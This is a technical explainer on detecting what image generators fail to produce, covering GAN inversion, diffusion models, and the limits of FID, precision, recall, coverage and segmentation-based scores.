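# Using inversion to find what image generators fail to produce

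## What it means for an image generator to be unable to produce something

An image generator is a neural network that turns an input, usually a list of random numbers, into a picture. People mostly judge a generator by its outputs, which show what it can make but give little idea of what it leaves out. Inversion starts from a real photograph and searches for the input whose output is closest to it. Anything in the photograph that is missing from that output may be something the generator cannot produce.

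*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) applies inversion to a network trained on photographs of church exteriors. In one example, the original photograph has a person in front of the church. The reconstruction shows the church without the person, with the scene filled in where the person stood. The training photographs include people, so the network had examples to learn from.

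Stating the result exactly takes a few terms. Write G for the generator and z for the latent code, the list of random numbers it starts from. In ordinary use a computer draws z from a fixed distribution, the prior, which is commonly a bell curve or a uniform distribution, and G(z) is the resulting image. The training distribution is the population of photographs that the generator ought to imitate, here outdoor views of churches. The range of G is the set of all images G(z) for any allowed z, however improbable that z may be. Given a photograph x, inversion looks for

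z* = arg min over z of ℓ(G(z), x),

where ℓ measures how far apart two images are, for instance by comparing their pixels. The reconstruction is G(z*). Mode dropping is a generator's failure to produce some kind of content that is present in its training data. A church generator that fails to reproduce a photograph of a dining room has dropped nothing, because it never had dining rooms to learn from.

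### How the generators work

The church network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Training a GAN involves two networks. The generator makes images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given image is a real photograph. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real photographs and the second over random codes. Afterwards the discriminator is no longer needed, and one pass through G gives an image.

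Mode dropping can easily arise in GAN training. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that, against any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the single image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. An ideal discriminator, updated at every step, would counter this, but real ones do so only partly. Metz and colleagues trained small GANs on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, each a combination of three handwritten digits. With a discriminator a quarter the size of the generator, standard training yielded about 31 of the 1,000 combinations in 25,600 samples. They chose small networks because GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000.

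A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. During training, a computer adds noise of varying strength to each photograph, and the network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image x_t by minimising E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling as solving a differential equation that turns noise into data. The equation has a random version, which adds fresh noise along the way, and a deterministic one. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives the theorem that both produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, and notes that the deterministic version can cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 10. In the deterministic version, the starting noise alone determines the image, so inversion can use that noise as z.

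Most large text-to-image systems of recent years add a compression stage. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder expands the grid back into an image. The diffusion model then works only on the small grids, and the decoder turns its result into pixels. A text prompt enters through a separate encoder whose output feeds into the middle layers of the denoising network. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, use Stable Diffusion as their standard example of the design. (The word "latent" in the name refers to the compressed image, not to the random numbers that generation starts from.)

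*Emu* (2023) describes the common autoencoder as cutting the number of pixel positions by a factor of 64 while raising the values stored at each position only from three to four. This compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The decoder cannot restore everything, and *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) treats the autoencoder's reconstruction quality as an upper bound on the quality of any image the system generates.

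### Four claims behind one phrase

"This generator cannot produce people" may stand for any of four claims, and they call for different evidence.

**The image lies outside the range**, meaning that no allowed input produces it. This is literally true of nearly every photograph, so we learn almost nothing from it. For example, the handwritten-digit generator in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2016) takes an input z of 100 numbers and produces an image of 784 pixels. Its range therefore has at most 100 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and a real digit will almost surely lie slightly outside it. *Invert and Defend* (2019) likewise observes that a generator cannot represent many training images. The narrower claim worth testing is that no image in the range contains a person, or anything close to one, where this photograph has one.

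A generator is unable to produce an image if no possible input yields it. Failing to find such an input is evidence of this only if the search would have found one that existed. Bau and colleagues therefore tested their search on images the generator had made, for which a perfect match exists, before trusting it on photographs. A generator whose input has fewer numbers than the image cannot produce every image. This argument does not apply to diffusion models that work directly on pixels, because their starting noise has as many numbers as the image. In a latent diffusion model, it applies to the decoder.

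**The image lies in the range but sampling almost never reaches it.** For example, some code z may produce a church with a wedding party outside, but random draws land near that z only once in ten million tries. Someone who only draws samples will not notice the difference between this case and a true gap. Establishing this case requires finding a code whose output contains the people and estimating how often the prior yields such codes. The code alone refutes the claim that the content is out of range.

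Whether a generator can produce an image depends on which inputs are allowed. Creswell and Bharath inverted a generator, trained with a uniform prior, on characters from alphabets absent from its training data. The mean absolute pixel error was 0.045 when they kept the input z inside the interval that the prior covers, and 0.023 when they allowed values outside it. The generator could therefore come markedly closer to those characters, but only with inputs that normal sampling would never supply. An analyst who leaves z unconstrained is testing a larger range than a user can sample from.

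**The content appears but is distorted.** The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows early GAN images in which objects are present but look too flat or too squarely aligned with the frame. An output is evidence of distortion when a viewer, or a network that labels objects, can still identify the object and also point to what is wrong with it.

Bau and colleagues had half expected dropped classes to appear as noise or poor rendering, but found scenes with the objects left out. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model’s blind spots* describes another reconstruction from the same work in which a couple kissing on church steps has vanished, but a wedding-dress texture remains on the cathedral door. This example is hard to classify as either omission or distortion. The two overlap, and the classification depends on the person or system doing the labelling.

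In latent diffusion, a failure can come from either the diffusion model or the autoencoder. *SDXL* (2023) attributes most of a scene's composition to the diffusion model and improves fine local detail by improving the autoencoder. *Emu* reports that the commonly used autoencoder loses detail most noticeably in small objects. Passing the photograph through the encoder and decoder alone, without diffusion, shows which errors come from the autoencoder. If a distant face is already distorted at that point, the diffusion model did not cause the distortion.

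**The model can produce the content, but the prompt or settings do not elicit it.** Wording cannot cause this in Bau and colleagues' church generator, which takes no prompt, but it often does in text-to-image systems. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers* reports that human-written captions in large datasets focus on the main subject and usually omit the background and composition. A model trained on them may be able to render a background object well but link it only weakly to its name. Replacing half the captions with machine-written ones improved the results. Settings also matter, since guidance, a term added during sampling to pull the image toward the prompt, changes which images the model produces.

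Getting the same network, with unchanged weights, to produce the content once under another wording or guidance strength is enough to settle this claim. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, Kandinsky and PixArt suppress or exaggerate relative to natural images. Rombach and colleagues had written that diffusion models, because of how they are trained, do not show the mode collapse of GANs. The suppressed concepts suggest that this was too optimistic if it means that nothing goes missing. But suppression of a concept in the output is compatible with all of the explanations above except plain distortion.

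### Why samples cannot show that an image is out of range

Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of scene once in a million draws. A batch of 10,000 images, the sample size that Bau and colleagues used for their object counts, will contain no example 99 times out of 100. More generally, if n independent samples contain no instance of something, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n, which is 3 in 10,000 for a batch of this size. This bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so sampling alone can't show that something is outside the generator's range, which would mean its frequency is exactly zero.

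Searching for one particular photograph by sampling is even less practical. Metz and colleagues note that landing near it by chance would take an exponentially large number of samples.

Looking at samples is also misleading, and looking at more of them does not help. A generator that drops difficult content can use its capacity for common, easy content, which may well make its typical image look better. Metz and colleagues saw something like this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects and animals. They compared standard GANs with GANs trained by their own method, which lets the generator's updates account for how the discriminator will respond. The samples showed no obvious difference in quality. They then took training images and searched for the z that best reproduced each one. The standard GANs had an average squared pixel error of 0.0231, against 0.0181 for the strongest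 version of the new method, and gave the best match for only 0.63% of the images. The test is suggestive, but they ran each search from only three random starting points. Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, needed more than 100 starts for a stable result with other GANs and images. Some of the gap on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect searches that missed the best z.

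A real photograph supplies what the samples lack, namely a definite thing that ought to be there. The whole analysis runs as follows:

1. Label the objects in a large set of generated images and in the training photographs, and find the classes that the generator under-produces.
2. Choose real photographs that contain those classes.
3. Invert the generator on each photograph.
4. Run the same search on images that the generator made, to see whether it finds matches that certainly exist.
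5. Compare each photograph with its reconstruction, object by object.

### Where the idea came from

Inversion began as a tool for editing photographs. Zhu and colleagues wanted users to be able to change the shape or colour of a shoe by scribbling on a photograph of it, while keeping the photograph realistic. They found the closest image that a GAN could produce and edited that image. They then applied the change to the original photograph, because the GAN's image usually lacked some of the original's detail.

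Creswell and Bharath named the procedure the same year, and the survey *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) credits them with the first use of the term. *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) lists two GAN designs, CoGAN (2016) and BEGAN (2017), whose developers also searched for the z that produced the closest match to a target image. In late 2016, Metz and colleagues were already using the leftover error to measure how much a generator had dropped.

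In an expanded paper, also titled *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, Creswell and Bharath (2018) went beyond an error score to name a specific missing part. They wrote that if no suitable z exists, the generator may be unable to model the image or some attribute of it. In their example, a pair of red shoes was reconstructed without laces.

Image editing again led Bau and his colleagues to the large-scale version. They had built GANPaint, which lets people add or remove things such as trees and doors in their own photographs. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) describes the method. Bau told MIT News that he was helping an artist use GANPaint and, as usual, trying to reduce the numerical reconstruction loss. Then the group looked at the pictures themselves. "People were getting dropped out selectively," he said.

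## What FID, precision and recall show about missing content

Developers usually evaluate an image generator by comparing a large batch of its images with a batch of real ones. The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, first converts each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. FID then measures how far apart the two batches of features are, so lower is better.

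### The FID formula and its blind spot

Write μ_r and Σ_r for the mean and covariance matrix of the real features, and μ_g and Σ_g for those of the generated features. *Free-support Wasserstein Resampling in Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the standard formula:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the average real features and the average generated features. The covariance matrices show how much each feature varies from image to image and how each pair of features varies together. The second term compares the real and generated covariance matrices, and it equals zero when they are identical. In this term, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

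FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose that one feature takes the values −2, 0 and 2 in real images, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and that a generator produces only −1 and 1, each half the time. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1 (for the real images, 4 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/8 = 1). The Fréchet distance between them is therefore 0, although the generator never produces any of the real values.

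*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that every feature distribution with some variation has a different distribution that matches it in this way. A popular alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), compares averages of products of up to three features. KID is also 0 in the example, because both sets of values are symmetric around zero. The averages of the fourth powers differ (4 for the real values and 1 for the generated ones), but neither score uses them.

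Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. With 2,048 features, a generator would have to match 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances while still getting the images wrong. Chen deliberately produced a near-match by starting from noise and adjusting 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for a fresh set of 512 real photographs. Real photographs do not score 0 against other real photographs because a finite batch gives only an estimate of the mean and covariance. A good FID therefore does not guarantee good images, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a case this extreme.

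### How FID responds when content goes missing

In most experiments that remove content from a set of images, FID gets worse. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2022), Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues trained a GAN to draw handwritten digits on request and generated 1,000 images of each digit. They then replaced each image of the digits 1 to 9 with a new zero with probability P, so the set ranged from equal numbers of all ten digits at P = 0 to only zeros at P = 1. FID rose as P approached 1.

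Chen measured how reliably FID detects missing classes in small sets of images. Each trial compared the features of 200 real images with those of 200 others that lacked some classes. Chen shuffled the images between the two sets 499 times to see how large an FID would arise by chance. The actual FID was significantly larger than chance in 93% of trials with two of CIFAR-10's ten classes removed, and in 94% with half of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes removed. These were the highest detection rates among the eight scores compared.

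Niedermeier, Mordido and Meinel (2020), in *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic*, found a partial exception. Their real set contained half of a dataset's classes, and held-out photographs stood in for generated images. In this stand-in set, they replaced the real set's classes one at a time with classes that the real set lacked. FID rose almost linearly with the number of classes replaced on CIFAR-100 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, it stopped rising once three of the five classes had been replaced.

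This design adds new classes as it drops the original ones, which may explain the stall. The first five classes of CIFAR-10, in its standard order, are aeroplane, car, bird, cat and deer. If the researchers followed that order, the first three replacements were dog, frog and horse, which left only animals in the test set. The last two, ship and truck, gave it three kinds of animal and two kinds of vehicle, like the real set, so its average features may have moved back towards the real average. If so, FID can understate an omission when a generator fills the gap with something similar.

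FID is also much less sensitive to small omissions than to large ones. Suppose a class makes up a fraction p of the real images, and its average features differ from the average of everything else by a vector d. If a generator drops this class but gets everything else right, the overall mean shifts by p·d, which adds p²‖d‖² to FID. The covariance term also shrinks roughly with p², as long as the remaining images vary in the same features. Dropping a class that makes up 20% of the dataset therefore adds about 400 times as much to FID as dropping an equally distinctive class that makes up 1%.

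A small rise in FID is easy to miss among other changes. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports that FID varied by up to ±14% between consecutive training iterations of a StyleGAN trained on faces. The number of images affects FID even more. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) compares one generator of brain scans with the same collection of real scans at different sample sizes. The average FID was 169.5 with 25 images per set and 67.3 with 500.

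FID also responds poorly when a generator produces every kind of content but with too little variety. When Chen shrank all variation in the features by 5%, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms. In a larger test with 2,500 images per set, shrinking the variation by 10% slightly improved FID, from 19.50 to 19.43. The choice of features contributes to the problem. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) computes FID separately within each class and shows cases where a collapsed generator scores better than a diverse one. In those cases, features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, exposed the collapse.

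Even a clear rise in FID does not show what caused it. Swapping the real and generated batches leaves the score unchanged, so it can't be used to tell too little variety from too much. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two StyleGAN setups with almost equal FIDs. One produced good faces with limited variety, while the other produced varied faces, nearly all of them of low quality. Similarly, a church generator's FID may get worse because people are missing from its images or because the stonework is blurry.

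### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Precision and recall separate these two kinds of failure. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could plausibly produce. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate recall as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images (50,000 of each in their main experiments) and convert each one to features with VGG-16, another image classifier.
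2. For each generated image, find the distance to its third-nearest neighbour among the other generated images, and draw a sphere with that radius around it.
3. Treat all the spheres together as the region that the generator reaches.
4. Count the share of real images that lie inside at least one sphere.

Precision is calculated the other way around, by drawing spheres around the real images and counting the generated images inside them. Recall can be very low even when FID is quite good, as it is for the lemons and broccoli generated by BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Photographs of lemons do not vary much, so a generator can miss most of that variation and still stay close to the real features on average.

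A few outliers can inflate recall, because it places the spheres around generated images. An output far from all the others has distant neighbours and therefore a very large sphere, which may contain real images that the generator cannot produce. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) added such outliers to a batch of StyleGAN images, and recall increased by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms. They proposed two replacements, density and coverage, which use spheres around the real images only. Coverage rose by less than 2% in the same test.

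| Score | Spheres around | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real images | Share of generated images inside at least one sphere |
| Recall | Generated images | Share of real images inside at least one sphere |
| Density | Real images | Average number of spheres that contain a generated image, divided by k |
| Coverage | Real images | Share of spheres that contain at least one generated image |

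Here k is the number of neighbours that sets the radius, and Naeem and colleagues use k = 5. A generated image raises density more if it lies in a crowded part of the real data than if it lies near an isolated photograph. Density can exceed 1.

All four scores are correctly 0 in the one-feature example above. In any large batch the same few values repeat many times, so each point's nearest neighbours have the same value as the point itself, and every sphere has radius zero. Since no generated value equals a real one, no sphere contains a point from the other set.

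Coverage also has a known value for a perfect generator. Take one real image and sort all the other images, real and generated, by their distance from it. The image counts as uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. When the real and generated distributions are identical, every ordering is equally likely, so with N real and M generated images

expected coverage = 1 − [(N−1)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)…(M+N−k)].

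For large batches of equal size, this is about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 for k = 5. Recall has no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues drew both batches from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, recall was 0.67, so a recall well below 1 does not by itself show that anything is missing.

### Why recall can stay flat while content disappears

In the digit experiment of Alaa and colleagues, FID rose steadily, but recall did not change until P reached 1 and only zeros were left. At P = 0.9 the generated set still contained about 100 images of each other digit, down from 1,000. Recall measures whether the generator reaches a region at all, and 100 sevens are enough to reach the region of sevens. Also, when there are fewer sevens, each one lies further from its nearest neighbours and gets a larger sphere, so the spheres together can still contain most of the real sevens.

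Naeem and colleagues found the same pattern with real rather than generated digit images. Recall did not fall until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, whereas coverage fell gradually. In an artificial distribution with ten clusters, recall fell when they removed the clusters one at a time but hardly changed when they thinned out nine clusters together. So recall responds to the complete loss of a kind of content, at least in simple cases, but misses thinning.

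The coverage formula shows why coverage drops earlier. Suppose the real set has 1,000 sevens, they form a cluster well apart from the other digits, and the generated sevens are perfect apart from their number. Expected coverage of the real sevens is 0.97 with 1,000 generated sevens, 0.87 with 500, 0.38 with 100 and 0.05 with 10. The spheres around the real sevens stay the same size, so more of them are empty when there are fewer generated sevens.

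Recall can even rise when generated images are removed, although it should fall. Nishankar and colleagues started with 500 real brain scans, each from a different patient, and 500 scans from a diffusion model. They removed 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of the generated scans, recomputing the spheres from the remaining scans each time. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, using features from a network layer chosen in advance. It also tended to rise at each of the network's other eleven layers. The remaining scans were further apart, so their spheres expanded and contained more real scans. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

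Nishankar and colleagues removed scans at random, not by kind, so what they call mode dropping is only a smaller sample from the same generator. Recall should not have risen, nor does the fall in coverage mean that the generator can produce less than before. By the formula above, even a perfect generator's coverage would fall from 0.97 to 0.60 if an analyst compared 500 real scans with 100 generated ones. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size.

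The starting value of 0.384 is more informative, because the sets were then equal in size and a second group of real patients scored 0.970. But a real scan can count as uncovered even if the model produces similar anatomy, because slightly wrong texture alone can push the generated scan outside the sphere. The score therefore doesn't show that the model drops 62% of the kinds of brain scan.

### Rare content and missing parts of a scene

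Coverage does best in these experiments, but it does less well in other tests. When Chen removed two classes from CIFAR-10, coverage showed a significant difference in 86% of trials and recall in only 10%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with half the classes removed, the figures were 33% for coverage and 28% for recall. Coverage probably did worse there because a set of 200 images from 200 classes has about one image per class. The sphere around a real image must then extend into other classes to reach its neighbours, and generated images from those classes can fall inside it.

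The same thing happens to rare content in larger sets. If five or fewer of the real images show an object, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each must be an image without it. With the 10,000 images that Naeem and colleagues recommend, coverage may therefore not detect the loss of anything that appears in fewer than about 6 of them.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple tests of six pairs of such scores on artificial data. Coverage passed both when clusters vanished one by one and when they thinned out together, while recall passed only when they vanished one by one. But when the generator first lacked real clusters and later added invented ones, recall passed and coverage failed. None of the six diversity scores passed when a single broad cluster replaced two separate real ones. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a generator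 is good in absolute terms.

The individual passes and failures are less certain than this general conclusion. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reran the tests with the original code and got seven different results, which it attributes to different random seeds.

Unlike FID, recall and coverage check each real photograph separately, so an analyst can list the uncovered photographs and look for what they have in common. However, both metrics compare features that describe a whole image, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose theirs partly because they place less emphasis on exact spatial arrangement. A photograph of a church with a small figure at the door may lie so close to generated churches without people that it counts as covered. Finding the missing figure requires labels for the objects within each image, which Bau and colleagues used to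 compute the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD).

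## Counting which objects and concepts are under-produced

Most photographs of churches contain no people, so inverting them would not test whether a generator can produce people. Bau and colleagues therefore first measure how much of the picture each kind of object takes up in real and generated images, using what they call Generated Image Segmentation Statistics. They then invert photographs of the objects that take up less of the generated images than of the real ones.

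### From labelled pixels to a list of classes

The counting depends on a segmenter, a network that labels every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. Bau and colleagues use one called Unified Perceptual Parsing, which chooses among 336 classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 images from random latent codes, and take a random sample of 10,000 training photographs.
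2. Run the segmenter on all 20,000 images.
3. Record how many pixels each class covers in each image.
4. Average these areas over each batch, and compare the two averages class by class.

Most classes are absent from most images, so Bau and colleagues sort the classes by how common they are in the photographs and concentrate on the common ones. They examined three GANs trained on bedrooms and several Progressive GANs trained on other scenes. These are the main shortages they name:

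| Generator | Scenes | Classes with too little area |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP (2017) | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN (2018) | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN (2019) | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |

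StyleGAN produces about the right amount of the beds, curtains and cushions that WGAN-GP lacks, but it still produces too few people. Rarity alone does not explain such shortages, since people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator under-produces people more. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

The average area of a class depends both on how many images contain it and on how large it is in them. If the average area of people falls by half, the generator may be producing half as many images with people, or the same number with people covering half the area. An analyst can distinguish these cases by also counting the images in which the class covers more than some minimum area. The distinction matters for inversion because a generator that only makes people too small may well reproduce a photograph of a distant figure.

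Chance also produces differences, especially for rare classes. If a class appears in 1 photograph in 100, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 examples. A generator that produces it half as often yields about 50, and chance would hardly ever cause a gap that large. For a class that appears in 1 photograph in 1,000, the counts would be about 10 and 5, which could easily be luck. Checking many classes also makes false alarms likely. At the usual 5% significance level, about 17 of the 336 classes would seem wrong even for a perfect generator.

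Bau and colleagues measured the effect of chance by comparing two random samples of real photographs. The small differences between the samples indicate how large a gap between generated and real images must be before it deserves attention.

### Fréchet Segmentation Distance and its largest terms

To compare whole generators, Bau and colleagues combine the class differences into the FSD, which uses the FID formula but replaces the Inception features with the area of each class. For bedrooms, the FSD was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN.

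The FSD between two samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, and between two samples of real churches it was 2.57. Even a perfect generator would score about this much with 10,000 images per batch. StyleGAN's bedroom score is about four times the value for real bedrooms, so its objects still differ measurably from those in the photographs.

The published scores must be based on rescaled areas, not raw pixel counts. If a class's area has a standard deviation of s pixels across photographs, its averages in two samples of 10,000 photographs typically differ by about s × √(2/10,000). A floor of 5.57 squared pixels would then require every class to have a standard deviation below about 170 pixels, or 0.25% of a 256-by-256 image. The area of a bed varies far more than that between bedroom photographs. FSD values are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit of area.

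An invented example shows how the FSD can hide a missing class. Suppose that the areas of different classes vary independently. The formula then reduces to a sum over classes k,

FSD = Σ_k [(μ_g,k − μ_t,k)² + (σ_g,k − σ_t,k)²],

where μ is the average area, σ is the standard deviation, and g and t stand for the generated and training images. The table gives areas for a church generator in percent of the image.

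| Class | Average area, real → generated | Standard deviation, real → generated | Contribution to FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 → 0.1 | 2 → 0.5 | 0.81 + 2.25 = 3.06 |
| Sky | 20 → 17 | unchanged | 9 + 0 = 9 |

If all other classes match, the FSD is 12.06, and three quarters of it comes from the sky, even though the generator has lost only 15% of the area of sky and 90% of the area of people. Restoring the people completely would lower the FSD only to 9, while fixing just the sky would lower it to 3.06.

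In practice, people would probably make up an even smaller part of the score. Every pixel gets exactly one label, so the 3.9 percentage points that people and sky lose must go to other classes. If they all go to buildings, the change in average building area adds 3.9² = 15.21 to the FSD. This brings the FSD to 27.27, and people account for 11% of it.

FSD also doesn't account for how certain each difference is. With 10,000 images per batch, the standard error of the difference in the average area of people is √(2² + 0.5²)/100, or about 0.021, so the drop of 0.9 is about 44 standard errors. If the sky's area has a standard deviation of 15 in both batches, its drop of 3 is only about 14 standard errors. The evidence that the generator under-produces people is stronger than the evidence for sky, even though people contribute less to the score.

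An analyst choosing photographs to invert should therefore read the chart of individual classes. It helps to divide each class's generated area by its real area, which gives 0.1 for people and 0.85 for sky. Bau and colleagues then select photographs with many pixels of an under-produced class, so that its absence from a reconstruction is easy to see.

Unlike the chart, FSD captures which objects appear together. Suppose lamps and bedside tables each have the correct average area and a standard deviation of 1. Their areas have a correlation of 0.8 in real bedrooms but are uncorrelated in the generated ones. The chart of averages shows no difference, while the covariance part of the formula gives an FSD of 0.42. A high FSD with no large gap in the chart may therefore point to wrong combinations of objects, or to areas that vary too much or too little.

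### A disagreement between FID and FSD

In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report both scores for ten ways of training a GAN. They trained on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories. Their method uses features from the discriminator to sort the training photographs into 100 clusters, and trains the generator to produce images for each cluster. It needs no human labels. A class-conditional GAN works the same way but uses the dataset's labels instead of clusters.

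| Training groups | ImageNet FID | ImageNet FSD | Places365 FID | Places365 FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human class labels | 35.14 | 115.1 | 8.12 | 58.17 |
| Clusters from a pretrained classifier | 38.41 | 90.03 | 8.66 | 75.51 |
| Clusters from the discriminator | 40.30 | 82.46 | 9.56 | 87.67 |
| None | 54.17 | 129.7 | 14.21 | 125.4 |

On ImageNet, the class-conditional GAN has a better FID than Liu and colleagues' method but a worse FSD. The three GANs with the best FIDs are in the opposite order by FSD. The other seven are in the same order by both scores, except for one swapped pair. On Places365, the top three are the same by both scores.

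The original table has an upward arrow beside FSD, indicating that higher values are better. This appears to be a misprint, because Liu and colleagues describe FSD as a measure of discrepancy, treat their low values as an improvement, and use a downward arrow in a later table.

Liu and colleagues do not explain why the two scores disagree on ImageNet, but the choice of features may account for it. Inception-v3 was trained to tell ImageNet's classes apart, so FID probably favors a generator trained with the same labels. For example, drawing the wrong breed of dog may worsen a generator's FID, but a segmenter with a single class for dogs will not detect the mistake. The segmenter does measure how much of the picture is sky, wall or people, whatever the image's class. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of their clusters corresponded to people and animals instead of individual ImageNet classes,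 and training on such clusters may have helped the generator produce people and animals in the right amounts. On Places365, the label names the kind of scene, which largely determines what objects belong in it, so good labels should improve both scores.

This explanation remains a guess. The study gives only one score per GAN, so it is unclear how much retraining the networks would change the scores. Liu and colleagues also used 50,000 images per score, which lowers the noise floor, so their scores are not comparable with those of Bau and colleagues.

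### Learning the list of concepts from data

A segmenter can count only the classes on its list. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel, Agrawala and Lubana replace this fixed list with 32,000 visual concepts learned by a sparse autoencoder.

They start with DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images without human labels. It turns each image into a set of feature vectors, most of which describe one small patch. A sparse autoencoder then breaks each feature vector a into a few parts,

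a ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z₃₂₀₀₀D₃₂₀₀₀.

Each D_k is a fixed direction representing one concept, and the activation z_k measures how strongly that concept appears in the patch. Activations are never negative, and at most five of the 32,000 can be nonzero. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close to a as possible. Because the network can use only five directions at a time, each one tends to represent something recognisable, such as wood grain. Bohacek and colleagues also require every direction to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, which keeps the concepts from changing much between training runs. They name each concept by looking at the images that activate it most.

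They trained this autoencoder on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. They then took 10,000 pairs of photographs and captions from LAION, the web collection behind many text-to-image models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky each generated one image from every caption. For each concept k, the score compares the average activation in the generated images with that in the photographs:

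δ(k) = σ(average generated activation − average real activation), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A score of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2.

### The sign and scale of δ

Anyone who recomputes δ should check its sign, because the paper contains two incompatible definitions. It introduces the "energy" of a concept through the rule that probability is proportional to exp(−energy), so that high energy means low probability. It then gives δ as σ(generated energy − real energy), with averages over the images, and claims that this equals

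P_g / (P_t + P_g),

where P_g and P_t are the concept's probabilities in the generated and real images. But putting P = exp(−energy) into this ratio gives σ(real energy − generated energy), which has the opposite sign.

The experiments use the autoencoder's activation as the energy. A high activation means that the concept is present, not that it is improbable, so subtracting the real average from the generated one gives the intended result. For example, if a concept has an average activation of 3.0 in photographs and 0.5 in generated images, then δ = σ(−2.5) = 0.08, and the concept counts as suppressed. With the subtraction reversed, δ would be 0.92 and the concept would count as exaggerated. One of the paper's appendices reverses the subtraction and another does not, but the reported examples fit generated minus real.

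The scale of the activations also matters. Activations cannot be negative, so the difference cannot fall below minus the real average. A concept with a real average of 0.5 would have δ = σ(−0.5) = 0.38 even if the model never produced it. Only concepts with a real average above 2.2 can count as suppressed under the formula as printed.

That is hard to reconcile with a concept as uncommon as a bird feeder, which must be absent from nearly all of the 10,000 photographs. The published scores therefore probably use rescaled activations, and the appendix does mention a normalisation step. An analyst with a different autoencoder should check the scale before reusing the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. For rare concepts, the ratio of the two average activations may be more informative than their difference.

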